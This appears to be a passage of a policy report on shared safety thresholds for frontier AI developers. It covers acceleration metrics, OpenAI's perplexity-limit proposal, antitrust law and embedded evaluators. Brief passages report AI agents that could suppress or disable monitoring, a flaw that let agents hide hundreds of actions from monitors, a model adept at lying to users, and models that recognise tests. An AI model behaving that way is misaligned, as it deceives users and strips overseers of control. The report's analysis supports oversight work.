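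The baseline also has to be fixed. If the rate of progress doubled every year and each year's rate was compared with the previous year's, the ratio would always be two, even after three years, when progress would be eight times as fast. But a fixed period can still be a poor choice. Extending the baseline period for Mythos Preview to November 2025 lowers the baseline rate from 16.4 to 13.3 points a year and raises the ratio from 2.7 to 3.3.

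Separating AI's contribution from other causes, such as more computing power, is even harder. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether models are also improving unusually fast at AI research tasks and whether the developer has suddenly increased its computing power. They also argue that rapid progress may justify more safeguards whatever its cause, since better models raise the risk of biological and cyber attacks.

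The cause still matters because it affects how long the acceleration is likely to last. If the cause is more computing power, the acceleration will probably last only while the company can keep buying more, but if it is AI, each model may speed up work on the next. A shared minimum standard could require safeguards after any large acceleration and a halt to development only if AI probably caused it.

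Attribution also affects whether Anthropic has met its own threshold. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but called this very uncertain. If progress is now 1.9 times the old rate, the other 20% of the acceleration would have raised it to about 1.18 times the old rate without AI. Anthropic's wording compares progress with what it would expect without significant AI contributions, so the relevant ratio would be 1.9 / 1.18, or about 1.6. Progress therefore looks less close to the threshold than it does when compared with the past rate.

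### The companies' measurements of their own acceleration

Outside reviewers have scrutinized Anthropic's figures more than OpenAI's and have found problems. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. A main piece of evidence was a survey of how staff used the models. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research showing that people struggle to estimate the effects of such use accurately. It added that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation.

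Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version of the report, which METR had read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was accurate, but it left out how close the estimate was to the threshold.

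METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher quoted by Mowshowitz, goes further and reads the November assessment as showing that Anthropic had crossed it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but did not say whether the company had crossed the threshold. He promised a company report on that question within weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

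The November assessment is the best outside check so far. METR's staff spent 11 weeks on it, interviewed about 15 employees, and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. They judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

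Other researchers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish's reason was that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers accelerate. This is a difficulty for a shared threshold, because the best evidence of acceleration may also show developers how to achieve it. A standards body could have several evaluators examine the same private data and publish only their separate estimates, so the public would at least know whether they agreed.

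Productivity figures are a poor substitute for measuring how fast models improve. In polls and interviews, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express. The company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Staff may have overestimated the effect, or other factors, such as waiting for experiments to finish, may have slowed progress. Either way, a threshold based on productivity would lead to a very different conclusion from one based on the models.

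In September, OpenAI said that its agents could do some research tasks that would take skilled researchers several days, but that this was not yet recursive self-improvement. Its log-perplexity figures improved sharply in 2026, but in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation. The two companies' figures therefore suggest different causes, but they measure different things, and nobody outside OpenAI has checked its explanation. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that third parties can't verify the figures either.

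### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

OpenAI has proposed limiting how capable models become rather than how fast they improve. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, argue for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could rise as safeguards improved and people became more capable.

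The first check would cover monitorability, which is how reliably people can tell what a model is doing and why. Developers currently rely heavily on chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. Pachocki expects such methods to become less reliable as models improve, and models to recognise tests more often. He suggests that developers might, for example, need a successor to these monitors before passing a limit. He also thinks AI could produce a sudden run of advances in training methods as early as 2027, probably too fast for work on monitoring to keep up.

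Perplexity would be one common measure, alongside other evaluations, for deciding when a model had reached a limit. Assuming natural logarithms, as is usual, a log-perplexity of 0.76 corresponds to a perplexity of e^0.76, or about 2.1. The model is then as uncertain about the next token, on average, as if it were choosing among 2.1 equally likely ones. Pachocki expects further major abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, or a perplexity of about 2.0, but doesn't know what they will be.

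Such a limit avoids several problems with the five-times rule. It needs no baseline years, and it applies whether people or AI systems made the improvement. Developers can also measure a base model's perplexity before they train it to reason or use tools, so they can check the limit before the model is ready for release.

The main weakness, which Pachocki concedes, is that perplexity doesn't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. A developer held at a perplexity limit could keep improving its models through such reasoning. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's figures changed little from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Some of the change might also come from how OpenAI measured the figures. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact. Another concern is that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4. Longer tokens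 are harder to predict, so a model's score per token can look worse even if it predicts the text just as well. Measuring the score per character would remove most of this effect.

Pachocki points out that some text is inherently unpredictable, so log-perplexity has a floor that nobody knows. If the floor on OpenAI's code were 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38% of the remaining avoidable error. If it were 0.30, the same step would remove only 13%. Equal steps on the scale could therefore represent very different gains in ability, which makes it hard to decide how far apart to set successive limits.

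The proposal leaves the most important details open. OpenAI still gives no figure for the first limit and doesn't specify what evidence would show that a model is monitorable enough. The proposal also doesn't settle how to enforce the limits or what part governments would play. A drafting group could start by defining the evidence for monitorability. For example, testers could make a model misbehave in known ways and count how often its monitors noticed. By the arithmetic for ruling out an ability, 59 detections in a row would show that the monitors miss fewer than 5% of such cases. But the result would cover only the kinds of misbehaviour the testers had thought of, and a model that hid its intentions might be harder to catch than one told to misbehave.

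The developers also have to want the same measure. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) noted that neither Pachocki's essay nor TechCrunch's report on it mentioned any other developer agreeing with his proposal. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has said it prefers evaluations of what models can do, but he complains that it hasn't named a specific alternative. Developers could use perplexity to decide when a model needs closer examination, and capability tests to decide what safeguards it needs. They would need a shared sample of text that none of them had trained on, and someone other than OpenAI to keep it.

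## Getting competing companies to agree

Developers that accept the same measure may still not want to be the first to keep to it. Suppose two companies sell equally capable models, and each can adopt a strict threshold or a lax one. The figures here are invented, in billions of dollars a year. If both are strict, each loses 2 to testing and delay. If only one is strict, it loses 6 because customers leave, and its rival gains 3. Expected harm to the public is 100 if both are lax, 20 if both are strict, and still 80 if only one is lax, because attackers can use that company's model. Each company bears 5% of the harm through lawsuits and lost reputation.

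| | A's result | B's result | Harm to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both strict | −2 − 1 = −3 | −2 − 1 = −3 | 20 |
| A strict, B lax | −6 − 4 = −10 | 3 − 4 = −1 | 80 |
| A lax, B strict | 3 − 4 = −1 | −6 − 4 = −10 | 80 |
| Both lax | 0 − 5 = −5 | 0 − 5 = −5 | 100 |

A does better by being lax whatever B does. It gets −1 instead of −3 if B is strict, and −5 instead of −10 if B is lax. The same is true for B, so both companies end up at −5, although both would prefer the −3 they would get if both were strict. Felstead, a lawyer who studies competition law and AI, quotes a 2019 paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues that describes safety as a "collective action problem" of this kind.

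There is some evidence that companies reason this way. In 2023 an open letter asked all developers to pause large training runs for six months. It attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but no developer paused. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) attributes this to developers' lack of confidence that the others would follow. On the other hand, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 with no agreement in place. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that the model had proved adept at lying to users in tests. However, a company has its own reasons to withhold a model that deceives its customers.

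It also applies better to misuse than to loss of control. An attacker needs only one lax company, but each model that might escape control adds its own risk, so a company that is strict when others are not reduces the risk of losing control more than the table suggests.

### What a common floor changes

If both companies have to meet the same minimum standard, the only rows left are those where both are strict or both are lax, and both companies prefer the strict row. But promising to meet the standard isn't enough, because a company that breaks its promise while the other keeps it still gains 2.

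A penalty for breaking the floor can remove this temptation. With a penalty of 3, a company whose rival is strict gets −3 for keeping the floor and −4 for breaking it, so it does better to comply. But if its rival is lax, it does better to break the floor, getting −8 rather than −10. Each company will therefore comply only if it expects the other to, so they need a way to check on each other. Only a penalty above 5 would make compliance the better choice whatever the rival did.

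If two developers agree on a minimum safety standard, it doesn't bind a third that hasn't accepted it. Attackers could use the third developer's model instead, so much of the harm the standard is meant to prevent would remain.

An agreement also doesn't guarantee that the shared threshold is strict enough. The companies in the example prefer strict thresholds only because they bear 5% of the harm. If they bore 2%, each would lose 2.4 when both were strict and 2.0 when both were lax. They would then agree on the lax threshold, and the public would suffer five times as much harm as under the strict one. This is a reason for the drafting group to include people who don't answer to the companies. It also suggests that making developers pay for more of the harm they cause would help negotiations.

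### Clauses that depend on what rivals do

Several companies' frameworks address the possibility that competitors won't adopt comparable safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes a provision on marginal risk, the risk that OpenAI's own model adds to what already exists. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguard requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

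Unlike a moving baseline, which affects whether a model crosses a threshold, OpenAI's provision allows weaker safeguards for a model that has already crossed it. OpenAI argues that its safeguards can prevent less harm once a dangerous model is available elsewhere. This is plausible if the other model's weights can be downloaded, but less convincing if that model is a monitored service whose owner could soon fix the problem.

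Critics answer that such clauses let companies lower their standards together. Suppose two companies' safeguards block 95% of dangerous requests, and a third company releases an equally capable model that blocks 60%. The first two could drop to 65% and still be more protective than the third. They could also argue that the drop adds little risk, because attackers already have an easier option. OpenAI's conditions would stop it from becoming less protective than the least careful developer, but that developer would in effect set the standard for everyone.

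The clause might also discourage a rival from being lax. In the payoff example, B gets −3 if both companies are strict and −1 if only B is lax. But if B knows that A will respond by becoming lax too, it can expect −5. Threats like this can sustain an agreement, but carrying one out would raise the harm to the public from 80 to 100. OpenAI might also carry it out by mistake, because it can see a rival's safeguards only from outside. A shared criterion could require an independent evaluator to confirm the rival's shortfall, and could put an end date on any reduction.

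Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it no longer commits to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. A footnote in its May 2025 policy had already allowed it to lower its requirements if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protections.

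Anthropic explained this position in a June 2026 essay, which Felstead quotes. It argued that a company that paused alone "would change who the front-runner is" and little else, and might leave everyone less safe if less cautious developers caught up. Anthropic also said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

The reasoning matches the example, in which a company does worst when it alone is strict. But a lead is hard to measure, and the company itself judges whether it has one. In a close race nobody has a significant lead, so the pledge would lapse when competitive pressure was greatest. Critics can fairly say that the original pledge was valuable because it didn't depend on anyone else.

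The June offer is more useful to a drafting group because it is a promise to be strict if others are. Google's framework is similarly conditional. Such promises achieve nothing if every developer waits for the others. A common minimum standard that takes effect for all of them on the same day would meet everyone's condition.

### What competition law allows

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, restricts agreements between rivals. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal *per se*, regardless of the companies' reasons. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. The Department of Justice, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all sue, and private plaintiffs can win three times their losses.

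The table draws on Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) and Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a law firm's analysis.

| What rivals share or agree | Legal risk | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A minimum price for safer models, even to pay for safety research | Very high | Price fixing is illegal per se |
| Which customers or sectors each company will serve | Very high | Dividing a market is illegal per se |
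| A joint pause, a delayed release or a cap on capabilities | High | A court may see a limit on output |
| Release dates, prices or product plans | High | Rivals can use them to compete less, even without a formal agreement |
| Technical standards and conditions for deployment | Uncertain | They may affect how companies design and sell products |
| Test methods and joint red-teaming | Usually low | They improve safety without limiting what anyone sells |
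| Incident reports, vulnerabilities and defences | Usually low | They resemble the cyber threat data that the agencies approved in 2014 |

Most of the work of drafting a shared criterion is in the last three rows of the table. The antitrust risk rises when the group decides what a company must do after its model crosses the threshold. A requirement to add safeguards resembles an ordinary product standard, while a requirement for everyone to stop training resembles a limit on output. OpenAI's proposal that no developer should pass a given log-perplexity until monitoring improves is probably closer to a limit on output, because the developers would all be agreeing to hold back their products.

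Felstead examines four versions of a pausing scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023, and shows that the legal risk depends heavily on the design. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and so little legal risk. If the developers sign a contract to pause whenever one of their models fails a set of tests, a court may well treat the contract as illegal per se. They could instead each hire the same auditor, who would tell all of them to pause when any model failed. This is easier to defend because the tests are independent, but one company's failure would still hold back another company's products. If a law requires the pause, obeying it does not break competition rules.

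Commitments, verification and consequences for defectors would solve the bargaining problem, but Felstead points out that they also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. A drafting group could lower this legal risk by having each company promise only what it will do with its own models, though no company would then have any assurance about its rivals.

A safety motive may not help companies much in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called that argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". AI developers could argue that their case is different because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall on people who never bought the product. A court might accept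 that, but a company's lawyers would hesitate to rely on it.

Existing statutes offer partial protection from antitrust liability. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must apply the rule of reason to joint research ventures and standards bodies, and ventures and bodies that notify the government can limit damages to the actual loss. The Act would probably cover jointly designed tests, but it excludes agreements to restrict what members sell, so Felstead suggests amending it to allow transparent, time-limited pauses. A 2015 statute exempts companies that exchange information about cyber threats, and the Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for frontier model risks.

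### The dispute over a waiver

Amodei raised the legal question in his September essay on slowing AI development. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he wrote that the government need not take part in safety discussions between companies but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded within days. Speaking for himself and without naming Anthropic, he said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulations and an antitrust exemption, because the combination would protect them from new competitors.

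OpenAI did not support the request either. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, thought OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not need a waiver to talk about safety. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that Altman wrote that the company did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before it began.

Other officials took a similar view. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law was sufficient and offered a meeting to any developer with a concern. According to Mondaq, Jonathan Kanter, who led the division under President Biden, said that genuine collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* also argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver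 suggests.

These statements conflict less than they seem to, because Lehane and Kanter were talking about safety work, which is mostly lawful, while Amodei also wanted companies to coordinate their pace, which may not be lawful. It is unclear how narrow the companies' requests have been. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the campaign for an exemption "a ruse".

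A lawsuit soon showed that the legal worry was real. On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of other subscribers. They claim that the companies agreed to slow development, largely on 12 September, when the other companies' leaders publicly endorsed Amodei's essay. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own but object to "collective restraint".

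Their evidence of an agreement looks thin, since praising an essay isn't obviously a commitment to do anything. But defending a case like this takes time and money even if the companies win. The FTC or the Justice Department can say that it won't sue, and a court may find its opinion persuasive, but only Congress could stop subscribers or state attorneys general from suing.

Antitrust specialists mostly favour guidance over an exemption from antitrust law. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the anonymous views of a group of experts, nearly all of whom opposed a special exemption from Congress. Several wanted the Justice Department to use business review letters, in which it tells companies how it would probably respond to a plan they have described. One noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

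The US Federal Trade Commission and Department of Justice withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and in 2026 they opened an inquiry into replacing them. The old guidelines presumed some projects were lawful, for example when the partners together had no more than 20% of the market or when at least three independent research efforts competed with theirs. The leading AI developers would struggle to meet either condition. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, has asked the agencies to give companies more legal certainty about joint work on standards and safety testing.

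A business review letter seems the most practical route for a drafting group. The group could describe its tests, its rules on information and what happens when a model crosses a threshold, and ask for an answer before companies sign. If the criterion includes a joint halt, recommending that part to legislators would be safer than putting it in a private agreement.

### Whether joint criteria protect incumbents

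Ferguson's suspicion that established companies use safety rules to keep others out is an old objection. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, made the same complaint about Amodei's proposal, arguing that "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" should not write the rules. According to Tom's Hardware, the Chinese state newspaper China Daily called the proposed arrangement a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

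Much of the burden comes from fixed costs. If assessing a model cost USD 5 million, a company with USD 50 billion in revenue would spend 0.01% of it, while one with USD 50 million would spend 10%. Larger companies also employ people who can already run the tests, and they know the methods because they helped choose them.

Developers of open-weight models may be unable to comply at all, because they lose control of a model once they release it. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that Amodei considers such models harder to keep safe for this reason, while their supporters see the lack of central control as a strength. The White House adviser David Sacks has warned that scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture, in which companies bend rules to their own advantage. Companies that sell closed models do stand to gain from stricter rules on open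 ones, but the difference in risk they point to is real.

The usual reply is to exempt models below a certain capability level, as Hassabis proposes. This works well at first, but the cost of building a model with a given capability falls over time. A small company may be able to build next year what only the leaders can build now, and a fixed level would then apply to that company too. Open-weight models already outscore virologists on the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, so a threshold based on that test would affect those models' developers immediately.

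The drafters could raise the level as the frontier advances, so that it always covers only the few best models. This would keep smaller developers exempt, but it would also exempt models with abilities that were recently considered dangerous. If the criterion exists to prevent a particular harm, the level should stay fixed unless defences improve. Reducing the cost of compliance would be better than exempting a dangerous model. Felstead notes that pooling computing power for safety work would help smaller developers. A standards body could also charge fees in proportion to revenue and publish its testing software.

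One way to judge whether a criterion is meant to shut out competitors is to check how it would affect the companies that wrote it. If they already meet it and their competitors don't, it may still be justified, but the drafters should have to show that no version competitors could meet would give the same protection. A criterion that would have delayed one of the drafting companies' own recent models is less likely to be meant to shut out competitors.

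### Meta's reasons for staying out

Meta has declined, on principle, to coordinate. It favours a decentralised approach in which no private or public body governs AI development and each company is responsible for the safety of its own products, ETV Bharat reports. Zuckerberg has also argued that developers already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace, according to Fladgate.

In terms of the payoff example, Zuckerberg is saying that companies bear a large share of the harm, or that customers reward caution. If either is true, a company can be strict alone without losing out, and there is no bargaining problem. This may be right for failures customers notice, such as an agent that deletes their files. It is less likely for a biological attack, where the victims may have no connection with the company and the damage could exceed anything the company could pay for.

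Meta's approach has advantages. If every developer used the same criterion, a mistake in it would affect all of them, whereas companies deciding separately might make different mistakes. Separate decisions also raise fewer questions under competition law. But attackers can choose among the companies' models, so the errors don't average out, and the most lenient decision matters most.

Meta's position allows some joint work. It belongs to the Frontier Model Forum and signed the White House accord, whose signatories agreed to meet regularly and establish safety standards, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. Meta might therefore accept shared tests, or adopt a published minimum standard in its own name, while still refusing to let another body decide whether its models meet that standard.

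### Comparing secrets through a third party

Companies that agree in principle on shared criteria still have reasons to withhold information from each other. Test results for an unreleased model would show rivals how capable it is and perhaps when it will be released. Internal thresholds can reveal which abilities a company expects its models to have soon. Companies also keep their test questions secret so that attackers don't see them and they don't end up in rivals' training data.

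Companies also have a legal reason to be cautious about testing each other's models. Felstead notes that a company with access to a rival's unreleased model may be able to infer commercially sensitive information from it, even if both companies intended only to test safety. OpenAI and Anthropic have been negotiating terms that would avoid some of this risk, because the testing would cover only commercially available models and neither company would keep the other's data. The Frontier Model Forum's members have had an agreement to share safety information since March 2025, but few details of how it works are public.

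An independent evaluator can compare models and results that companies won't show each other. Each developer would sign a separate contract, submit its model or its results, and receive its own score. The drafting group would receive only what it needed to set the threshold. Because the companies couldn't see each other's results, the evaluator would have to check that the results were comparable.

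Averages are a poor way to report the results when there are so few companies. If two companies have an average score of 48%, the one that scored 44% knows that the other scored 52%. With three companies, as in the group planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, any two that shared their scores could work out the third's. The evaluator could instead report how many models exceed a proposed threshold. If two of three are above 50%, the company below the threshold learns that both rivals are above it, but not their exact scores.

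An exchange of information can still be unlawful when it goes through a third party. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit against Atlantic City casino hotels that had given private data on prices and occupancy to the same software company, which then recommended room rates. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) contrasts this with a 2025 ruling in which another appeals court rejected a similar claim about Las Vegas hotels, so the law isn't settled. The hotels were sharing prices, which is much riskier than sharing scores on a biology test. But an evaluator for AI companies should still avoid collecting more data on prices or planned release dates than it needs to schedule tests, and should not share that data or recommend release dates.

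Thresholds are easier to compare than results, because a company can usually disclose the level at which it will act without revealing how close its models are. The evaluator could ask each developer privately for the lowest score at which it would add safeguards, then publish the range. If the answers were 40%, 45% and 70%, the group would know that two companies nearly agreed and that their disagreement with the third was about more than wording. Each company would have some reason to misstate its figure to pull the floor towards the one it preferred. The evaluator could discourage this by asking for the internal document in which the company set its threshold before negotiations began.

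## Checking, enforcing and revising the criteria

Once developers have agreed on a criterion, somebody has to check each company's test results and whether it then took the required action. Outsiders can repeat a test on a public model fairly easily, but they need much more access to learn whether a developer added safeguards before its own staff began using the model.

| Who checks | Access needed | Independence gained | Recent case |
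|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | None beyond what it has | None | OpenAI reports that its internal agents could disable monitoring (2026) |
| A rival | The model through an API, ideally before release and without filters | No stake in the developer's sales, but a stake in its own | OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models (2025) |
| An independent evaluator | Unreleased models without safeguards, internal records and staff | High, if it controls its findings and its funding | METR works inside Anthropic (2026) |
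| A government institute | Unreleased models, in several versions | No commercial stake, but politicians control its budget | American and British institutes test OpenAI's o3 (2025) |

### Self-checks, government tests and rivals

A developer can check more than anyone else because it has its own records as well as its models. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. An outsider testing the public model would almost certainly have missed this. But when a company checks itself, nobody else can tell how many such findings it has kept private.

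A government institute has no product to sell, and it can compare models from several companies. In a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey, OpenAI said it had given the American and British institutes early versions of o3 as well as the final launch candidates. The American institute tested cyber and biological abilities, and the British one tested cyber and chemical abilities, among others. But OpenAI granted this access voluntarily, and access to a model doesn't let an institute check how the company uses it internally.

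Rival companies can check each other's models with skills and computing power that governments often lack. In 2025 OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic found o3 better aligned than its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with simulated requests to plan terrorist attacks and design bioweapons. OpenAI found the Claude models more prone to certain jailbreaks than OpenAI's own models. In tests for false statements, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time.

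Anthropic's praise for o3 suggests that a company can report fairly on a competitor. But the exercise doesn't appear to have had an agreed threshold, so neither company could pass or fail. Both companies warned that the tests were artificial, and Anthropic admitted that its set-up might have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, especially in tasks with external tools. A shared criterion would reduce that risk by specifying the set-up in advance.

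*OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) reports that the two companies were still negotiating a cross-testing agreement on 22 September 2026, and that it would be legally binding. A binding agreement could stop a company from withdrawing when it expects a bad result. However, testing only commercial models means a rival would find a dangerous ability after customers already had it.

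Elon Musk has proposed that rival AI developers test each other's models before release, and he wants OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four Chinese developers to take part (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Testing before release would improve the timing but expose more trade secrets. Two companies testing each other might also be lenient, since each knows that its own model is next. With more companies, a standards body could assign testers by lot, so that a lenient tester couldn't expect the favour to be returned.

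### What independent evaluators can see and publish

Independent evaluators used to work mostly with models, but companies have begun to show them internal evidence too. For its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot risk report, METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. This evidence lets an evaluator check a company's reasoning as well as its scores, but readers have to trust the evaluator's account of it.

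An evaluator with access to evidence may not be free to publish its findings. In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a version without safeguards, along with the model's unedited written reasoning. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post (METR, 2026). METR disclosed this at the top of the post, which helps readers judge it. But a company's right to approve a post can still influence what the evaluator writes, even if the company never objects to anything.

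That summer METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher into OpenAI to examine its monitoring system. The researchers worked on site, accompanied by OpenAI staff, and used company devices that never left the premises. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions.

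A criterion should give the evaluator time to return and test a company's fixes, because the company can mistakenly believe it has fixed a problem. The evaluator also needs to update its verdict when the evidence changes. For Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR published its original review and an updated one that anticipated changes to the public report. METR promised a further update if other changes materially affected its opinion.

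### Embedded evaluators after the September pledges

Embedded evaluators work inside a company for weeks or months. In September, Amodei and Altman pledged to give such evaluators the same access as employees. Amodei wanted the evaluators to verify whether companies follow their safety practices and commitments.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for this work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess, a standard Accenture doesn't meet. Accenture may still do careful work, but it has more to lose from an unfavourable report than a non-profit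 that funds its own work.

In October Anthropic admitted six METR researchers on much better terms. They received company laptops, office space, and internal tools roughly comparable to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams use, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic also has two lower levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators such as SecureBio do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval.

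OpenAI announced its own pilot on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will examine whether models try to subvert human control and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers.

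The terms for METR at Anthropic and Apollo at OpenAI differ most in whom the evaluators can talk to:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | OpenAI approves staff in advance, and Apollo must involve the company before substantive talks with others |
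| Redactions | Only narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable |
| Explaining redactions in public | Allowed | Allowed |
| Using what staff say | No special condition reported | OpenAI must confirm it, or Apollo must establish it independently |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. If OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report that it declined. This is useful, but it doesn't help with evidence that Apollo never hears about.

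Critics think the pilot falls well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none had access to Slack, where staff discuss their work. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can often approve the members of the assessors' teams. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

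For a shared criterion, the scope of an evaluation matters more than whether the evaluators can use Slack. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the four projects but notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. All four could be done well without showing whether OpenAI had kept to a threshold. A drafting group should therefore write compliance checks into the evaluator's contract, along with access to the records of the decision.

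The evaluators also need enough people. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He compares the six with the teams of resident examiners at large banks. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports his concern. Mother Jones reports that three outside researchers had a total of six days on site and so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. However, six people might be enough to check one criterion thoroughly, because the criterion specifies which model, test and decision to examine.

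### Scoring what companies have promised

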